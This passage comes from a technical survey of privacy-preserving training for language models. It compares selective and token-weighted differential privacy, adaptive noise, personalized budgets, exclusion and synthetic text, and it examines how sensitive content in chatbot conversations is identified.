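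Ordinary DP-SGD reached 27.1 on WikiText-2 and 8.3 on ABCD, and non-private fine-tuning reached 20.5 and 5.0. With light marking, JFT did much better than DP-SGD, and most of the improvement came from the noise-free first phase. With the heaviest marking, DP-SGD did slightly better on WikiText-2 and much better on ABCD, and it also protected the unmarked words. The only version of DP-SGD that JFT beat in every row started from a model with the same extra mask and speaker tokens as JFT, and it did worse than ordinary DP-SGD, at 30.3 and 17.8.

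On classification tasks, JFT beat DP-SGD under all four rules. In classifying the sentiment of sentences, though, redaction alone was usually slightly better than using both phases, with 93.6% accuracy against 92.1% under the lightest rule. The private words helped so little on that task that the noise lowered accuracy more than they raised it.

The first phase doesn't need much text. Shi and colleagues used only ten redacted ABCD dialogues in this phase, all checked by hand, and still lowered the final perplexity from 8.3 to 7.8. Checking by hand matters because the first phase doesn't protect secrets that the redaction misses. To test this, they inserted the sentence "My ID is 341752" ten times and left the number unredacted. The model became much more likely to produce the number.

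Adding light noise to phase one kept the number hidden in this test. To calculate an ε for the missed secrets, the researchers multiplied the sampling rate by the estimated share of tokens that the marking program missed. They call the result an empirical estimate, and it can't be a guarantee. Sampling protects a record because the training algorithm decides at random whether to use it, but a missed secret is in the redacted text every time the algorithm draws that record, however few other secrets the program missed.

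A related method avoids training twice on the same text. In *Provably Confidential Language Modelling*, Zhao, Li and Wang (2022) remove duplicates and mask the private content they can detect. They then divide the sentences into those with private content and those without, and use DP-SGD only on the first group. When Shi and colleagues reimplemented this with the same amount of noise as JFT, its perplexity on ABCD was 9.1 under the lightest marking rule, compared with 6.1 for JFT. The method's guarantee is defined by comparing a secret with a mask instead of with another secret, so its ε isn't directly comparable.

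### Giving marked words more weight

Yu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs*, use the marks to change how much each token contributes to a record's gradient. Their method, ATDP, gives private tokens and very common function words a weight of 1 and all other tokens a smaller weight *w*. It adds up the weighted gradients of a record's tokens, clips the total and adds noise as in DP-SGD. If α is the share of tokens marked and *r* is the share of the gradient that they should supply, the formula for the weight is

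$$w=\frac{\alpha(1-r)}{r(1-\alpha)} .$$

With 15% of tokens marked and *r* = 0.5, this gives *w* ≈ 0.18. However, the paper defines *r* as a share of the gradient's squared length, which depends on *w*², while the formula uses *w*. If squared length is proportional to the number of tokens, a weight of 0.18 on ordinary tokens gives private tokens about 85% of the total, not half. Of the four marking rules, the experiments used the one that marks the most tokens. At the shares that Shi and colleagues measured for that rule, the formula gives *w* ≈ 0.82 for WikiText-2 and 0.40 for ABCD, so ordinary words would have kept much of their weight.

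This step provides the ordinary formal guarantee for whole records. Regardless of how the weights divide a record's gradient, the clipping and noise that follow are the same as in DP-SGD, so ε is the same for the same noise, sampling rate and number of steps. Sensitive text, such as a diagnosis, therefore gets no smaller ε than the rest of the record.

Yu, Singh and colleagues say the noise mainly damages the parameters that store private content. But DP-SGD adds equally large noise to every parameter, and the weighting doesn't change that. Instead, the weighting makes private words a larger part of what the model learns from. Any forgetting could come from several rounds of heavy noise alone, and the experiments don't include a run with equal weights to test whether the weighting helps.

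ATDP is meant as a short final phase after other training, and that earlier training affects the guarantee. When ATDP follows redacted fine-tuning, the paper lists the result as DP with an ε below 2.58 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2. But the redacted phase adds no noise, so no record-level ε covers the whole pipeline, which has at best a selective guarantee, like JFT.

### What the canary tests can show

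Yu, Singh and colleagues tested memorization with the same inserted number, 341752. Such a planted secret is called a canary. They ranked all million six-digit numbers by how likely the model found them and calculated the canary's exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2 10^6-\log_2(\text{rank}).$$

A canary ranked first has an exposure of 19.9, and exposure falls by 1 each time its rank doubles. In the table, ATDP follows redacted fine-tuning.

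| Data and model | Perplexity: ATDP | JFT | DP-SGD | Exposure: ATDP | JFT | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 22.6 | 23.5 | 27.1 | 2.21 | 2.80 | 1.36 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 medium | 19.6 | 17.0 | 20.7 | 3.17 | 2.80 | 1.57 |
| ABCD, GPT-2 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 2.07 | 4.70 | 0.99 |
| ABCD, GPT-2 medium | 4.7 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 1.99 | 6.21 | 1.12 |

ATDP had lower exposure than JFT in three of the four settings, but also higher perplexity in three of the four. DP-SGD always had the lowest exposure and the highest perplexity. The perplexities for ABCD may not be comparable, because the DP-SGD figure for GPT-2 is identical to the one Shi and colleagues published, while the new paper's non-private model reached 3.4, much lower than the 5.0 in theirs.

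Small differences in exposure mean very little with a single canary. A number the model had never seen would have an average exposure of 1.44 and would reach 2.21 or more about 22% of the time by chance. The ATDP and JFT results for GPT-2 on WikiText-2 are therefore both compatible with complete forgetting. JFT's exposure of 6.21 for the larger model on ABCD is harder to explain by chance, because a value that high would occur only about 1% of the time.

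The number of updates also affects exposure. In tests on small language models fine-tuned on 3,200 records, *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) found that making one-eighth as many updates, without DP, lowered exposure by about 2 on average. Adding DP-SGD at ε = 8, and then tightening it to ε = 2, did not lower it significantly further. ATDP's noisy phase was much shorter than JFT's, so some of its advantage in exposure may come from training on the canary fewer times.

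### Where the 90% saving comes from

Yu, Singh and colleagues say that redaction followed by ATDP takes about 90% less training time than established private methods. Their figures for GPT-2 on WikiText-2 are 2.6 units of computing time for this method and 40.6 for JFT, a reduction of 94%. In the other three settings, the reduction was 87%.

ATDP saves compute only by making few passes through the data. Each pass needs the same clipping and noise as a pass with DP-SGD, so it should take about as much compute. DP-SGD can also stop early. When Shi and colleagues used it to train on WikiText-2 for 10 passes instead of 200, a 95% saving, perplexity rose only from 27.2 to 28.8. A fair test of ATDP would run JFT and DP-SGD for equally few passes, with their settings retuned.

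ATDP also requires considerably more computation than non-private training. The paper says that adding it to a non-private GPT-2 increases computation by about 10%, but its results table shows an increase from 0.6 units to 2.6, which is more than fourfold.

### Letting the amount of noise depend on the text

Other methods vary the amount of noise. In *Adaptive Differential Privacy for Language Modeling*, Wu, Gong and Xiong (2022) assume that private text is rare, so they measure how private a sequence is by a language model's perplexity on it. They convert the perplexities to scores between 0 and 1, average the scores over a batch and multiply the usual noise by that average.

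This doesn't give an unusual record more noise than its neighbours in the batch. With 4,096 sequences per batch, one sequence can change the average by at most 1/4,096. If the woman's conversation lands among thousands of familiar web pages, it gets the same low noise as they do. The noise level also depends on the records in the batch, but the standard accounting assumes that adding or removing a record doesn't change it.

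Wu and colleagues trained a model from scratch on WikiText-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia articles. With a noise multiplier of 1, perplexity fell from 7,583 under DP-SGD to 4,426 under the adaptive method, but ε rose from 4.2 to 6.4. Neither private model would be useful in practice, since the non-private one reached a perplexity of 257. The adaptive method also gave canaries slightly higher exposure than DP-SGD did. These results seem to show only the normal effect of adding less noise.

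*SA-ADP* (Etuk and Matrawy, 2025) goes further and adds no noise to unmarked tokens. It scores each type of personal information by sensitivity. It clips every token's gradient separately, then adds noise with a multiplier of 3 to tokens with high scores and 2 to those with low scores. The draft reports results for GPT-2 with δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Data | Perplexity without DP | SA-ADP | DP-SGD, σ = 3 | ε for SA-ADP | ε for DP-SGD, σ = 3 |
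|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 1.05 | 1.05 | 8.22 | 0.19 | 1.07 |
| ABCD | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| WikiText-2 | 2.95 | 3.05 | 133.5 | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Customer-service chats | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.51 | 0.64 | 1.53 |

These figures would mean very strong privacy at almost no cost, but a record-level ε can't follow from this procedure. Consider a training set *D* in which no record contains a marked word, and let *D′* be the same set plus one more such record. No token gets any noise. If every step uses every record, training on *D* always produces one model and training on *D′* always produces another (unless the extra gradients happen to cancel out). Let *S* contain only the second model. The definition of DP then requires

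$$1\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\delta .$$

No ε can satisfy the differential privacy inequality here unless δ is 1, because *e*^ε multiplies a probability of zero. Random sampling helps only when it never picks the extra record. At the draft's 10% sampling rate, three passes take about 30 steps, and the probability of picking the record at least once is 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%. So δ would have to be about 0.96 instead of 10⁻⁵.

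If a batch contains marked words, the noise added for them might also hide the unmarked words, provided the algorithm sums all the gradients into one update. But a record's protection would then depend on how much marked text was in the same batch, and differential privacy has to hold for every possible dataset.

SA-ADP doesn't achieve selective DP either. A transformer predicts each token from the ones before it, so the gradient for an unmarked word depends on any marked words earlier in the text. In "my lithium dose makes my hands shake", the gradient for "shake" carries some information about "lithium" even if only "lithium" gets noise. Shi and colleagues added noise to the hidden state of their recurrent network to stop this kind of leak, but SA-ADP has no equivalent step.

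The reported numbers are also inconsistent with the draft's own accounting. It uses Rényi DP at a fixed order of α = 32, where the conversion to ε adds log(1/δ)/(α − 1) = 11.5/31 ≈ 0.37. Even a procedure that leaked nothing would have an ε of about 0.37 under this accounting, so the reported 0.19 is impossible. The experiments also measure privacy only by ε, with no canary or other attack, so they don't show whether the marked words were hard to recover.

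### Measuring marked and ordinary words separately

If the goal is to protect private words, a test of privacy should look at those words. In *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Das, Kolling and colleagues (2025) measure privacy by a model's loss on sensitive tokens in its training data, where a high loss means the model predicts them poorly. They measure usefulness by its loss on ordinary tokens in new text. They used GPT-4 to mark which tokens were sensitive, and fine-tuned four models with one to seven billion parameters on simulated customer-service chats and invented student biographies.

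During normal fine-tuning on the chats, the models learned ordinary words before names and order numbers. This makes sense because an order number follows no pattern, so a model has to memorize it. For about the first five passes through the data, the models got better at predicting ordinary words in new chats. After that, their predictions levelled off and then got worse, while they kept memorizing the sensitive tokens. Stopping early would therefore have avoided some of the memorization without making the models less useful.

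Das and colleagues also looked at 5,000 passages that earlier researchers had found memorized in Pythia, a family of open models. Most seemed to come from code and scientific papers, including number sequences and repeated snippets of web code. Das and colleagues showed people 100 of the passages, and fewer than 10% of the participants considered them sensitive. Most therefore seem as harmless as the file hash that VaultGemma completed, but a memorized passage containing someone's address could still harm that person.

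The main comparison was between DP-SGD and LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices. For most of training, LoRA kept the smaller models' loss on sensitive tokens about as high as DP-SGD did, with roughly half the computation. The larger models memorized more with LoRA as training went on.

However, the DP-SGD runs in this comparison used a noise multiplier of only 0.1. Under the Rényi rule for a step without sampling, a single step with that little noise gives an ε of about 98 at δ = 10⁻⁵. LoRA was thus about as good as a version of DP-SGD that guarantees almost no privacy. The paper also proves that LoRA gives a record no more influence on an update than full fine-tuning does. But this doesn't imply a finite ε, because LoRA adds no noise and sets no fixed limit on a record's influence.

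A developer who doesn't need a guarantee can also skip the private words when calculating the loss. In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) use a public model to find the least predictable passages in the training text, then exclude them from the loss. They tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, using chats about code that contained 100 invented private values, such as account numbers. Each value appeared in 100 chats. An attacker who already had about three-quarters of a value and could make 128 attempts recovered 66.3% of the values after normal fine-tuning and 2.3% with the strongest masking. Excluding the same number of tokens at random didn't help.

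The model performed about as well on the coding tasks as it did without masking. Tyagi and colleagues state that their method has no formal guarantee. As with SA-ADP, this is because the model still takes the excluded words as input when it learns to predict the words after them.

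## Leaving the most sensitive records out or replacing them

The simplest way to protect the woman's conversation about her diagnosis is to leave it out of training. It then cannot affect the model, which is stronger protection than any privacy budget above zero provides. If one person in a thousand insists on ε = 0.01 and the rest accept ε = 1, dropping that person's record also lets the developer train with far less noise.

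Most of the evidence for personalized budgets comes from comparing them with a uniform budget set at the strictest level. Cyffers and Ziani (2026), in *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets*, consider that baseline too easy to beat. They propose a threshold baseline, which drops every record that requires a budget smaller than a chosen one and gives all the remaining records the chosen budget. It is nearly as easy to explain and audit as a uniform budget, and people who would have accepted less privacy get more than they required. Separate budgets are worth the added complexity only if they are much more accurate than this baseline.

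### Estimating an average

Cyffers and Ziani study a simple task. Each of *n* people has a number between −½ and ½, all from the same distribution, and the goal is to estimate the distribution's mean. The threshold baseline averages the numbers it keeps and adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which gives DP with δ = 0. If *n*<sub>ε</sub> people have a budget of at least ε, the expected squared error is, in the worst case,

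$$\frac{1}{4n_\varepsilon}+\frac{2}{(\varepsilon n_\varepsilon)^2}.$$

The first term is sampling error, which would exist even without privacy protection, and the second comes from the noise. The developer picks the threshold that minimizes their sum.

The personalized method is a weighted average. A record with a small weight can't move the result much, so the same noise hides it better. The best weights are proportional to the budgets, up to a cap τ above which a larger budget earns no extra weight. If *s* is the sum of the capped budgets and *q* the sum of their squares, the error is

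$$\frac{q/4+2}{s^2}.$$

Suppose two people have privacy budgets of 0.5 and 1. The threshold baseline has an error of 1/8 + 2 = 17/8 if it keeps both people at ε = 0.5, and a slightly larger error of 1/4 + 2 = 9/4 if it keeps only the second. The weighted average gives them weights of 1/3 and 2/3 and has an error of 37/36, less than half the baseline's. But none of these estimates is useful, because always answering 0, regardless of the data, would give an error of at most 1/4.

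With more people, the threshold and the weighted average can have nearly the same error. Suppose 1,000 records have a budget of 0.5 and 9,000 have a budget of 8. The best threshold keeps all the records at a budget of 0.5 and has an error of 2.508 × 10⁻⁵. The weighted average improves on this by less than 0.01%. Even with no privacy, the error would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, so a better method could reduce it only slightly.

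### The most that weighting can gain

Cyffers and Ziani prove that when some records are private and others are public, the threshold baseline's error is at most twice that of the best weighted average. If the private records alone give an estimate with error *a* and the public records alone give one with error *b*, the best weighted average of the two has error *ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is at least half the smaller error. The threshold baseline's error is no larger than that smaller error, which gives the factor of 2.

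The loss comes close to that much only when the two estimates are about equally good. With 10,000 private records at ε = 0.001 and 12 public ones, the ratio is about 1.95, but it drops quickly towards 1 when the proportions change.

With two finite budgets, the limit is 4. The noise in the weighted average depends on the sum of all the budgets, *n*₁ε₁ + *n*₂ε₂. The threshold baseline can reach a sum of (*n*₁ + *n*₂)ε₁ by keeping everyone or *n*₂ε₂ by keeping only the looser group, and the larger of these is at least half the full sum. Its noise is therefore at most twice as large, and its squared error from noise is at most four times as large. A similar comparison works for the sampling error. If the looser budget is above the cap, lowering it to the cap leaves the weighted average unchanged and cannot reduce the threshold baseline's error, so the limit still holds.

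For *m* different budgets, the limit is

$$\min\{(1+\log_2 n)^2,\; m^2\}.$$

The *m*² comes from the same argument, since the best threshold reaches at least 1/*m* of the full sum. The other part comes from ranking the records by budget. Suppose the best threshold reaches a sum of *u*. Then the *j*-th largest budget is at most *u*/*j*, because a threshold set at that budget would keep at least *j* records. Adding up *u*/*j* over all *n* records gives at most *u*(1 + log₂ *n*). For 10,000 people choosing among three levels of privacy, the limit is 9.

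Large gains are possible but require an unusual set of budgets. In one example, one person has ε = 1, two have ε = 1/2, four have ε = 1/4, and so on up to 512 people with ε = 1/512. At any threshold, the budgets of the people kept, each counted at the threshold, sum to less than 2, while the full budgets of all ten groups sum to 10. The threshold baseline's error is about 0.50, twice the error of always answering 0, while the weighted average's error is about 0.025.

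Cyffers and Ziani conclude that full personalization gains relatively little. That seems right for most mixtures, but a factor of 4 is what a developer would gain from four times as much data.

### When a looser budget stops helping

Chaudhuri, Miagkov and Courtade (2023), in *Mean Estimation Under Heterogeneous Privacy Demands*, explain why the weighted average has a cap. Giving more weight to people with loose budgets reduces the noise, but it also makes the average depend on fewer people, which increases the sampling error. Beyond some point the extra weight does more harm than good. If *k* people have a strict budget of ε and everyone else's is looser, nobody needs a budget above

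$$\varepsilon+\frac{8}{k\varepsilon}.$$

With 1,000 people at ε = 0.1, this is 0.18. Even if the others accepted anything from ε = 0.5 to no privacy at all, the best weighted average would still give them all ε = 0.18. In the example with 9,000 records at ε = 8, the cap is 0.516, so nearly all of those records' looser budget goes unused.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also prove that no other method can beat theirs by more than a constant factor. Making the weights proportional to the budgets, without a cap, can fail badly. If 999 people have ε = 0.1 and one person needs no privacy, the estimate depends entirely on that one person's data.

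Dong and Ge (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Gaussian Mean Estimation under Personalized Differential Privacy*, found a similar limit for data that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, where a single value can be arbitrarily large. With the budgets in increasing order, the error is at least of the order of

$$\max_k\;\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_k+\sqrt{n-k}} .$$

With *k* strict records, the other *n* − *k* records add only √(*n* − *k*) to the denominator, however large their budgets are. Dong and Ge also give methods that come within logarithmic factors of this bound, both when the budgets are public and when they must stay secret.

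### Why training may be different

A training step also computes an average, but of gradients with a huge number of coordinates. The total noise grows with the number of coordinates, while clipping keeps the useful signal from growing as much.

Lowy, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Differentially Private Model Training with Public Data*, give the error of a noisy average in *d* dimensions as

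$$\frac{V^2}{n}+\frac{2dB^2}{\rho n^2},$$

where *V*² is the variance of the records, *B* is their maximum length, and ρ is a privacy parameter that, like ε, is smaller for stronger protection. With 10,000 records, *V* = *B* = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the sampling error is 0.0001. The error from noise is 0.0000002 in one dimension and 200 in a billion dimensions. Results for a single average, where the noise hardly matters, may therefore say little about a language model.

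When noise is nearly all of the error, the cap no longer matters and only the sum of the budgets does. The table applies this to three mixtures of 10,000 records. Weighting gains less than 0.01% for a single average in all three.

| Records at ε = 0.5 | Records at ε = 8 | Sum if all stay at 0.5 | Sum if the strict ones go | Sum with separate budgets | Noise variance, threshold ÷ separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
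| 1,000 | 9,000 | 5,000 | 72,000 | 72,500 | 1.01 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 12,500 | 2.4 |
| 9,400 | 600 | 5,000 | 4,800 | 9,500 | 3.6 |

The first mixture resembles a large public corpus with a few private conversations. Dropping those conversations removes almost as much noise as separate budgets would, so the only good reason to keep them is what the model could learn from them. Separate budgets reduce the noise substantially when most records need strict privacy. These figures are only a guide to DP-SGD, because it uses Gaussian noise and random sampling.

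When private and public data come from the same distribution, a developer can either discard the private records or treat the public ones as private too. Lowy and colleagues prove that the better of these two policies is optimal up to constant and logarithmic factors, even in high dimensions, both for estimating averages and for training convex models such as logistic regression.

Those constants can still matter in practice. In one example with 9,920 private records, 80 public ones and 100 dimensions, weighting the two groups differently cut the error by a factor of 1.98. Lowy and colleagues also built a version of DP-SGD that combines a noisy average of private gradients with a noise-free average of public ones. Compared with the simple policies, it reduced test error on the small-photo dataset CIFAR-10 by 8–9% for logistic regression and by up to 18.9% for a larger neural network. They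 leave open what happens when public and private data come from different distributions, as web pages and conversations do.

Cyffers and Ziani expect similar limits for problems other than estimating averages but haven't proved them. Nobody has worked out the best possible personalized method, even for linear regression. A more accurate average gradient also doesn't guarantee a correspondingly better model.

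### Exclusion against IDP-SGD

In an appendix, Boenisch and colleagues compared IDP-SGD with exclusion on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using privacy budgets of 1, 2 and 3. To test exclusion, they dropped the records with a budget of 1 and trained on the rest at ε = 2. They also tried training on the groups one after another, each at its own budget, which worked best when the strictest group came first. The table shows accuracy in percent for two ways of dividing the records among the three budgets, listed strictest first.

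| Policy | Shares of 34%, 43% and 23% | Shares of 54%, 37% and 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at ε = 1 | 96.75 | 96.75 |
| Strictest group dropped | 97.6 | 97.1 |
| One group after another | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| Sample | 97.81 | 97.6 |
| Scale | 97.78 | 97.54 |

When the strictest group made up a third of the records, dropping it gave about 80% of the improvement that Sample gave. When the group made up more than half, dropping it gave about 40%. Dropping the group fell short of Sample by 0.2 points in the first case and 0.5 in the second. These differences are small, but they exceed the run-to-run variation of about 0.1.

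Exclusion had an advantage here because the budgets were assigned at random, so the dropped digits looked like the ones that stayed. Boenisch and colleagues warn that exclusion works poorly if, for example, most records in one class have the strictest budget.

### What exclusion loses

In a real collection, the people who ask for the most privacy probably write about different subjects from the rest. People who write about abuse, addiction or a rare disease have more reason to want a strict privacy budget than people who ask for recipes. If the developer drops the conversations with strict budgets, the model loses examples of these sensitive subjects and may be less helpful to the people who raise them. Public text can make up for some of this loss, but a medical website doesn't show how a frightened patient phrases a question.

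*Private Estimation when Data and Privacy Demands are Correlated* (Chaudhuri and Courtade, 2024) shows how serious this can be. Suppose a survey asks whether people have ever had depression. Half of the respondents demand a budget close to zero, and 20% of the others answer yes. If budgets are unrelated to the answers, 20% is a good estimate for everybody, and it improves as more people respond. If the two may be related, the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, and adding respondents doesn't narrow that range.

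Separate privacy budgets can't prevent this loss of information when the strict budgets are close to zero, because no method that respects such budgets can learn much from the records they protect. More moderate budgets keep some information that exclusion would lose, but sometimes very little. For example, the IDP-SGD model couldn't recognize most cats when they were given a strict budget. Weighted averages have a milder form of the same problem, since the answers of people with loose budgets dominate the result.

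### Replacing conversations with synthetic text

A developer can replace the conversations with synthetic ones instead of dropping them. The developer fine-tunes a language model on the original conversations with DP-SGD, uses it to generate new ones, and trains the main model on those without further noise. Later processing can't weaken a DP guarantee, so the guarantee for the original conversations holds no matter how many times the main model trains on the synthetic ones. The main model can then train on the web pages in the mixture without noise too.

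*ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such synthetic text passes on what the original records contain. It used two collections of about 200,000 training texts whose contents the model couldn't have known, whereas many earlier tests used tasks that language models can already do, such as telling whether a film review is positive. One collection describes invented creatures called Geminon, and the other consists of news from after the model's training data ended. Each fact in the main test appeared in about 200 records for Geminon and at least 200 for the news. The same four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model wrote the synthetic text and learned from it.

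The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

| What the model trained on | Geminon | News |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1.1 | 14.1 |
| Original texts | 96.4 | 70.4 |
| Synthetic texts without DP | 92.5 | 65.5 |
| Synthetic texts, ε = 100 | 13.7 | 20.6 |
| Synthetic texts, ε = 10 | 3.9 | 5.8 |

Synthetic text preserved most of the knowledge when it was generated without DP, but lost most of it with DP, even at ε = 100, which provides almost no privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, the model did worse on the news questions than if it hadn't trained at all.

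The private text still looked much like the original. On MAUVE, a measure of how closely two collections of text resemble each other, the Geminon text scored 0.83 without DP and 0.73 at ε = 10. The generator had learned the style of the articles but not which creature has which powers. Liu and colleagues suspect that clipping is part of the cause. Names and numbers are hard to predict, so they produce large gradients, and clipping shrinks those the most.

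Most of the loss seems to come from private training rather than from generating new text. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model directly on the original texts with DP, it did only slightly better. On the news questions, DP synthetic text began to help only for facts that appeared in about 600 articles. For facts that appeared in a single Geminon record, accuracy was 5.0% after training on the original texts and 0.8% with DP synthetic text, about the same as with no training. DP is supposed to keep a model from learning facts found in only one record, but this also means that synthetic conversations won't preserve the details of a rare case.

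A larger collection, which allows larger batches, might give better results. VaultGemma learned some repeated passages even at ε = 2.

Private Evolution uses a language model to propose texts, then selects those most similar to the private records through a noisy comparison, without any private training. It can't supply facts the model hasn't already learned. With a one-billion-parameter model at ε = 10, accuracy was 0.2% for Geminon and 9.2% for the news, slightly below the scores without training.

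DP synthetic text may be more useful for tasks that depend on style or broad categories. *SynthTextEval* (2025) reports that a classifier was less accurate when trained on synthetic text generated with DP at ε = 8 than on synthetic text generated without DP, but the DP text leaked less personal information. *SynBench* (2025) compared several ways of generating private text and found that none was best on every dataset. Even without DP, synthetic text rarely worked as well as real text.

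### Whether public text needs no protection

A developer who drops or replaces the conversations will usually train on the web pages without noise. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) argue in *Position* that text can be private even when anyone can read it. A researcher may put a phone number on a paper so that readers can ask about the work, without expecting a chatbot to give it out in other contexts. People may also post private information about someone else by mistake or without asking, and many people underestimate how much about them is online.

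Tramèr and colleagues imagine someone who finds their own details, taken from one of these unprotected pages, in the output of a "private" model. If that person asked why, the developer could only answer that it hadn't considered those details worth protecting. The researchers worry that such cases would make people trust DP less where it does protect them, as in a census.

They also doubt that public data help as much as the usual tests suggest. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, a model trained from scratch at ε = 8 was 39.2% accurate. A model first trained without DP on four billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1. But web images include many everyday objects like ImageNet's, so the model had little left to learn from the private training. Sensitive data may have much less in common with the web. An image model trained on web data scored only 59.6% on a medical test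 where guessing gives 50%.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest training on curated sources, such as Wikipedia, or on data whose owners have consented. Curated sources are much smaller than the web, and it was unclear whether training on them would help as much. Relying on consent is also difficult, because people who agree to share their data to improve a product may expect the developer to see it, but not other users.

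## Whether sensitive matter in a conversation can be recognised

Any policy that protects some text more than other text needs a person or program to decide which text gets more protection. That decision looks easy for the woman's conversation about her diagnosis, but a developer may have millions of conversations to sort, and in many of them the private part isn't a name or a number.

### What people tell chatbots

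*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) studied WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that users had agreed to share in return for free access. The researchers took 5,000 English conversations, at most one per internet address, and ran a commercial program that detects personal details such as names and email addresses. The program found such details in over 70% of the conversations, even though WildChat's curators had already used a simpler program to remove them. Nearly half of the translation requests contained personal details, perhaps because people paste in whole letters and documents.

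GPT-4 then labelled the conversations by topic. Almost 15% touched on something sensitive that isn't a personal detail, such as drug use or sexual preferences. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk for microdosing, and the detector flagged nothing. WildChat may contain more of this sensitive content than ordinary chat logs, since some people probably used the service to hide what they were doing.

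*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used complete ChatGPT histories that people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated in February 2026. Llama 3.3, an open Meta model with 70 billion parameters, found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. It assigned each of those messages to one of 20 categories, some of which appear in the table.

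| Kind of information | Share of messages with personal information |
|---|---|
| Job and education | 25.1% |
| Lifestyle and habits | 18.7% |
| Mental state, personality, mood | 11.6% |
| Location and travel | 11.0% |
| Money | 5.9% |
| Family and relationships | 4.0% |
| Physical health | 3.9% |
| Passwords and other account credentials | 1.9% |
| Mental health | 1.4% |
| Sexual orientation | 0.1% |

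With different data, *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of individual turns.

These shares depend heavily on definitions. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, also used Llama 3.3 on chats from the same group of donors and found health information in 38,165 of 179,057 conversations, or about 21%. Yet the figures in the table work out to only about 22,700 messages on physical or mental health. The main reason is probably that Zaman and Hoque also counted exercise routines, diets, and ages or jobs that people mentioned to explain a health question. Conversations whose main risk was a stigmatized condition, such as HIV or addiction, made up only 1.7% of the total.

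A developer's definition of sensitive matter therefore affects how much a method like Scale can gain. In the earlier example, strict records needed a noise multiplier of 3 and the others needed 1. If only conversations about stigmatized conditions are strict, the shared multiplier is 1.01. It rises to 1.17 if all conversations with health information are strict, and to 1.88 if 70% of conversations are strict because they contain some personal detail.

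### How conversations get into training

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the privacy policies of six American developers. All six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The researchers used policies from May 2025, except for Anthropic's, which they replaced with a newer version when the company switched from asking users' permission to letting them opt out.

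| Developer | Way to opt out of training | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | None stated | Indefinitely |
| Anthropic | Yes | 5 years, or 30 days for users who opt out |
| Google | Yes, but not clearly explained | 18 months by default, 3 years if a person has reviewed the chat |
| Meta | None stated | Indefinitely |
| Microsoft | Yes | Not indefinitely |
| OpenAI | Yes | Indefinitely |

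Even the developers that limited how long they kept chats seemed to keep some longer, mostly for safety investigations. Developers usually exempted business customers' chats from training. Only Microsoft's policy described removing names, phone numbers and sensitive personal data from chats before training on them.

An opt-out is a sensitivity label with two values, and users who do nothing get the less protective one. A developer who wanted finer labels could ask users for them, detect sensitive words with rules, or have a language model judge each conversation.

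### Asking the user

Users know things that no program can find in the text. For example, a woman who writes that she is staying at her sister's from Friday knows whether anyone is looking for her, which can make her location sensitive.

But users may not know what to mark. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) reports on students who thought aloud while using a chatbot. Some weren't sure what counted as sensitive, and one, working on a financial adviser's task, couldn't say which of the client's details mattered most. Convenience also affected what they protected. People who won't bother to delete a phone number from a prompt probably won't label each message either.

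Users' worries may also depend little on the topic. In the survey behind *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 47% of respondents had asked ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, although many had reservations about chatbot privacy. Whether they found it acceptable to pass on a chat depended mainly on terms that a "health" label does not record, such as whether the user had consented and whether the data were anonymous.

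Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, doubt that users can give informed consent, because even experts only partly understand what attackers can extract from a model. A secret also often belongs to several people. For example, a woman has no say if her sister describes the woman's diagnosis in a chat and marks it as harmless.

### Marking words by their grammar

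The four marking rules that Shi and colleagues used for selective DP rely on spaCy, a free language-processing program that identifies named entities (people, companies, dates and so on) and labels each word's part of speech and grammatical role. Each successive rule marks everything the previous one does, and more.

Yu, Singh and colleagues use the same rules and give a question about surgery as an example of a sentence that is private without naming anyone. Shi and colleagues' example is a friend's question to someone getting divorced. The table shows which words each rule marks. The markings for the surgery question are based on the rules' definitions, so spaCy's actual output might differ slightly.

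| What the rule marks | "What are you going to do about the custody of the kids?" | "What approach do you plan to take regarding your upcoming surgery?" |
|---|---|---|
| People, organizations, dates, places | Nothing | Nothing |
| All 18 types of named entity | Nothing | Nothing |
| Also proper nouns, pronouns, subjects and objects | what, you, custody, kids | approach, you, your, surgery |
| Also verbs | The same, plus going, do | The same, plus plan, take |

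The first two rules miss both secrets. The third marks "surgery", but only because the word is a grammatical object, and the rule would mark "holiday" in the same place. This is why the broader rules mark so much of a text.

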